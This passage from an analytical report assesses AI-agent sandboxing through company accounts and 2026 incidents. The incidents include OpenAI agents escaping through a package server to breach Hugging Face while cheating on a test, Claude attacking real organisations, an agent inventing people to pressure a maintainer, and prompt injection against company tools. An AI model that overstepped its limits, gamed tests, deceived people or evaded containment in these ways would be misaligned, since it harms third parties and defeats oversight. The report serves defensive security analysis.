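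The office assistant would have the same problem if the firm approved a file-sharing site. An employee needs the site to exchange documents with suppliers, but a stranger can open an account there too. The egress control would have to check both the site and the account that receives the file.

Cowork's virtual machine also hides its activity from the security software that many companies run on employees' computers to watch for signs of an attack. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A firm that relies on this software might reasonably choose a weaker sandbox that it can monitor.

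Anthropic says that standard components such as gVisor and the hypervisors held up, while the parts it had built itself failed. This is plausible because many more people have attacked the standard components. But the conclusion is based on a handful of flaws, and the standard components may have others that nobody has reported.

### Accounts from OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has similar defaults to Claude Code. It can read files almost anywhere, write only in the project folder, and use the internet only if the user allows it. These defaults suit programming, where the agent needs to read many files and the main worry is that it will damage something. They are a poor fit for the office assistant, because the firm doesn't want it to read the salary file. Codex administrators can make chosen files unreadable to the agent, but they have to know which files need protecting.

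In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen explains that before the sandbox, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. OpenAI's first prototype did not reliably limit network access. To avoid asking for administrator rights, it changed the settings that programs normally consult before they go online, but a program could ignore those settings. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory".

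OpenAI then made the sandbox run commands under a separate Windows account and used the firewall to block that account's traffic. Installation now needs administrator rights, but a program can't avoid the block by ignoring a setting. The prototype failed because OpenAI hadn't fully enforced its limit, whereas Anthropic's egress control failed because the limit it enforced allowed too much.

OpenAI (2026) also describes how its own staff use Codex. Administrators set limits that employees can't override, and Codex has to ask before it contacts an unfamiliar site. An automatic reviewer approves low-risk requests to leave the sandbox. Codex records prompts, approvals and blocked connections, which gives OpenAI's security team some of the visibility that companies found lacking in Cowork. OpenAI doesn't report how many attacks these measures stopped or missed.

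Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announces an early preview of sandboxes built into Windows. One kind restricts a single process, and GitHub's Copilot command-line agent already uses it. Another gives the agent its own account and keeps it away from the user's desktop and clipboard, so that logs can distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. Microsoft plans to add small virtual machines for riskier work. The post describes no failures and gives no measurements, so it is evidence of Microsoft's intentions but not of how well the sandboxes work.

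The strictest agent setting in Google's Antigravity runs commands in a sandbox and limits network access, but CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* reports that it was still vulnerable to prompt injection.

### How much these accounts prove

Company accounts can contain information that is hard to get in a laboratory. Anthropic's account shows how people responded to approval prompts in real work, and which assumptions proved wrong once outsiders examined the products. A benchmark would probably not have revealed that a failed virtual machine makes an office product unusable, or that security teams object to software they can't monitor. Willison (2026) praised the account because sandbox products are rarely documented in enough detail for an outsider to judge them.

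But none of these accounts has a control group. Anthropic doesn't compare similar users with and without a sandbox, so readers can't tell from its figures how many thefts or deletions the sandbox prevented. Changes to the model and the product over the same period could also have affected the results. Each company also decides what to publish. Anthropic's admission of several failures makes its account more believable, but readers can't know whether it left out others.

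The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected are a useful check because they cover 13 products and most come from outside the companies. Of the 207 that involved actual harm or a working attack, 42% affected something outside the project folder, such as system files or passwords. A sandbox that protected those files could have helped in those cases. In most of the rest, the agent damaged or deleted work in the project, which a typical coding sandbox allows.

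Zhong and colleagues also found that sandboxes can block legitimate work, such as running tests, while leaving the files inside them unprotected. Some users turned the sandbox off because of repeated requests to run failed commands outside it. Of the six major coding agents the researchers compared, three left the sandbox off by default, two turned it on but let users bypass it after a failure, and one had no sandbox.

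People are more likely to report dramatic failures than uneventful days, so these reports can't show how often agents cause harm. They do show that attackers aren't the only danger. Prompt injection contributed to the failure in 21 of the 290 reports, while the model simply did the wrong thing in 130.

### Whether the lessons apply to a weak model

The companies use models that resist attack fairly well, but much of what they learned should also apply to weaker models. The kernel blocks a forbidden request no matter which model made it, and no model can read a credential kept outside the sandbox. The disclosed flaws were in the surrounding software, so a firm that made the same mistakes would have them whatever model it used. In the exercise with the deceived employee, even a strong model followed the instructions almost every time.

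The sandbox limits how much one successful attack can destroy, but a firm whose model has weak guardrails will suffer losses inside the sandbox more often. The firm should therefore share fewer files and approve fewer sites than Anthropic does by default.

For the same reason, a firm shouldn't assume it can remove as many approval prompts as Anthropic did. Claude's own resistance to attack provides some protection when a command runs without a prompt. A weak model provides less, so the firm needs to tighten the limits before it lets commands run automatically. Keeping all the prompts isn't a good alternative, because if users caught 60% of harmful requests, as in Yan's study, 40% would still go through.

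Being able to undo changes is especially valuable with an unreliable model. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and needed less of the user's attention. A hijacked model probably wouldn't reverse its own damage, but the user still could. A leak can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads a sensitive file.

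A less capable model may be worse at finding its own way out of a sandbox. In tests by Marchand and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b escaped about a third as often as Claude Opus. This is only limited reassurance, because an attacker can plan the escape and use the model only to carry it out, and some models with weak guardrails are also highly capable. Strong models may also leave a sandbox without being attacked, as Anthropic has seen Claude do to finish a task.

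Cowork must be able to contact Anthropic's service, and the leak went through that connection. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has an advantage here, because the sandbox for the model's code needs no internet connection unless the task requires one.

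## Incidents in which containment failed

In 2026 several organisations disclosed that AI agents under test had hacked or tried to deceive people and companies that had nothing to do with the test. In most of these cases the agent overstepped while trying to finish its task, without anyone having attacked it. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls this "genie behavior". In other cases, including a huge theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, outsiders used a company's own AI against it. A firm with an easily manipulated model has more reason to fear attacks by outsiders than an agent overstepping, but the test incidents are much better documented.

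### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could reach an internal server that downloaded software packages from the internet and supplied them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this server to make it send their requests to the internet. The egress control failed because the agents were allowed to use a service that had more access than they did.

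The separation between agents failed too. Agents that were supposed to work alone shared one login for the package server, so they could leave each other notes there and pool what they had learned.

The agents were trying to cheat and guessed that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it. The break-in didn't improve their scores.

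OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the notes and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the package server, OpenAI took it offline and began blocking the flaws it knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day, almost eight weeks after the first unintended internet access.

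According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. Agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI stopped the test, removed the package server from that research environment, and required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine. It also now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests. Such monitors already existed, but OpenAI hadn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved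 its monitoring already knowing what had happened. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the run. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Open connections in Anthropic's and Meta's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

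Claude didn't have to defeat a sandbox to do this, because the test environment was connected to the internet. Irregular, an outside testing company, ran the environment, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic had left the connection open. Neither company had checked that it was closed. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so it mostly took the real systems it found for part of the exercise.

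The most serious harm was to a company that had the same name as a fictional target. Claude extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. In another case, Claude published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third case, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The models used only basic techniques in all three cases, such as exploiting weak passwords.

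The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic didn't find them until 24 July. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. That fairly describes the open connection, but it doesn't excuse everything Claude did. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real but never stopped for that reason, whereas a newer research model did. Anthropic finds this hopeful but acknowledges that three incidents are too few to compare models.

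Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on its vendors. In a later assessment, it admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including a deliberately broken task with no legitimate solution.

Meta had a similar incident with the same testing company, Irregular. The National CIO Review's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test* reports that a configuration error gave a Meta model internet access, and that the model exploited a software flaw to enter another company's systems and modified part of them. According to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, Irregular said that the model hadn't escaped a sandbox and that no issues remained open. Irregular is preparing guidance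 on running such tests securely. Meta has not named the affected company or disclosed whether the model exposed any data, so outsiders can't judge the harm.

### A British test with internet access allowed

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left internet access on and had the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off to find out what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

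The virtual machines around the agents kept them out of AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But AISI had not limited what the agents could do online. It acknowledges that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), while the other five models never did. These rates are a poor guide to the models' behaviour elsewhere. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

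The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July, when data left through a network used to hide the origin of traffic. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. AISI is now adding finer limits on network access and monitoring that can block an action during a test. Staff will have to justify internet access each time and check that a task can be solved in the intended way.

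### Outsiders who used a company's own AI

Thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026. Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) reports that they used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. Accounts differ on what the AI tool did. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that the attackers had compromised engineers' computers for months and used the tool to reach the wallet systems. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that AI tools helped them reach the engineers' devices. In both accounts, the attackers used AI tools to gain access that those tools should not have given them.

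The unauthorised withdrawals lasted nearly four hours, and Radar Digital puts the amount blocked at $2.85 billion. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance has since rebuilt systems and revoked the affected engineers' credentials.

Binance's own AI tools became part of the attack on the company, according to an expert in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, instead blames employees' "vibe coding", or programming by giving instructions to an AI, which overstates the importance of one step in a long intrusion. Attackers who control an engineer's computer may not need to jailbreak anything, since they can give the tool instructions in the engineer's name. A more robust model might have followed those instructions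 too, as Claude did in Anthropic's exercise with the deceived employee. Tighter limits on what the tool could access would have protected the company more reliably.

Outsiders took over some well-known Instagram accounts with even less preparation. Willison describes how they asked Meta's support chatbot to link an account to a new email address, and it did. The chatbot could skip the normal steps for recovering an account, so a sandbox around it would not have stopped them. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource, which a sandbox controls, and what the agent may do there. The chatbot was supposed to have access to Instagram accounts, but ordinary software should have checked that the person asking owned the account.

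In March, Willison (2026) recorded a case closer to the stranger's email in the office assistant example. An outsider used prompt injection on an AI system that sorted incoming issue reports, and this compromised the production releases of Cline, a coding tool. Because the system read text from the public, it should not have had any path to software that customers install.

### What the test incidents say about weak models

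The test incidents can't show how often an outsider would successfully hijack a weak model, because no outsider tried. The models were also among the most capable in existence, and they were working on hacking tasks without their usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product.

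These incidents are better evidence about the boundaries, because a hijacked model can use a connection left open by mistake just as Claude did. The delays in noticing also matter, since a firm with less monitoring than OpenAI or Anthropic could easily take longer to notice.

A small open-weight model probably couldn't have discovered the flaws in OpenAI's package server, but guessing weak passwords takes much less skill. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable hacking ability soon.

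One part of the OpenAI incident resembles prompt injection, because an agent accepted an order from a source with no authority to give one, though the source was another copy of a model and not a criminal. The agent had hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no permission. Another agent then wrote "GO" in the shared notes, and the first treated this as authorisation. Other agents read the notes and refused to take part.

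### Whether sandboxing is enough

Some commentators see these incidents as ordinary security failures. Alderson, a technology blogger, suggests that they reflect AI companies' approach to security. Safety training and filters make bad behaviour less likely, whereas a security fix has to close a hole completely. XBOW, which sells AI agents that test customers' security, argues in *Engineering the Impossible* that the companies failed to enforce the limits of their tests, and that a proxy outside the agent should block every address not approved in advance.

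The Anthropic and Meta cases fit this view well, because someone could have found the open connection by testing. Such a proxy would also have stopped Claude from uploading its malicious package. But OpenAI's agents got out through a service they were allowed to use, so a list of approved addresses is only as safe as the least safe service on it. XBOW also uses a second model to review every action and claims that an agent can't convince or bypass it, but the experiments on filters and model judges give little reason to believe that of any model.

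Others doubt that anyone can build a practical sandbox without such holes. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which concluded from tests with GPT-5.6-Cyber that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is "not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent". Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports on a flaw that could let data out of a widely used commercial sandbox through an approved server. AIR, the security start-up that found the flaw, knew of no case in which anyone had exploited it, but said that the sandbox's maker, Vercel, didn't yet know how to fix it.

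The events that cryptographer Matthew Green recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) support both sides of that question. OpenAI's agents chained together previously unknown flaws, which no checklist would have caught. But OpenAI also ignored an early warning and rebuilt its server without patching a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Agents later used a public kernel flaw to get deeper into its systems. Green adds that in September, after tightening its controls, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had found another way to contact an outside chatbot.

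In a passage quoted by Willison, Green also points out that agents in separate sandboxes changed each other's behaviour through the package server they shared. Personal assistants that exchange email or documents could do the same, and a malicious instruction that made each assistant pass it on would spread like a computer worm. Even a flawless sandbox around each assistant wouldn't prevent this, because the assistants need to read and send email to do their job. Rules about which text may influence an outgoing message, like those in the designs discussed earlier, would address the problem more directly.

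Whiteley (2026) argues in *The AI escape is a red herring* that the real problem is the inability to tell a good sandbox from a bad one. This seems right for buyers, because "sandbox" can mean a sealed virtual machine or one connected to a mail server, a package server and fifty approved websites. Most useful agents need some connections.

For a firm with a small, weak model, configuration errors are more urgent, because exploiting them takes no skill and the firm can find many of them by testing. If the model is both easy to hijack and good at hacking, the firm should assume that the sandbox will sometimes fail, and keep anything it can't risk losing out of the machine's reach. OpenAI similarly recommends several independent controls for each purpose, so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all.

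### Failures without a total

Incident reports can't show how well sandboxes work, because they record failures and omit most of the attacks that sandboxes stopped. Suppose 1,000 hijacked agents try to escape their sandboxes and five succeed. If the owners notice three of the escapes and report two, the public learns of two failures. The public would learn the same if only ten agents had tried and five had escaped, but the sandboxes would then have failed 50% of the time instead of 0.5%.

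The public usually learns of a successful defence only when it was part of a larger failure. OpenAI's technical report mentions that its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through the package server. If the agent had given up after being blocked, OpenAI might not have published anything about the attempt.

Unnoticed failures bias the record in the other direction. Anthropic found its incidents because it searched for them after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI recognized its own connection to the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. A company that reports no incidents may therefore have good containment or poor monitoring.

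Even the reports that give totals don't measure how well a sandbox works. Agents reached real targets in about 0.004% of the runs that Anthropic reviewed and took unauthorised action in 8% of AISI's. The second rate is nearly two thousand times the first, but AISI had allowed internet access, and the two organisations set different tasks and counted different things. Measuring how much a sandbox helps requires running the same attacks with and without it, as Jing did on a small scale, and none of the incidents allows that comparison.
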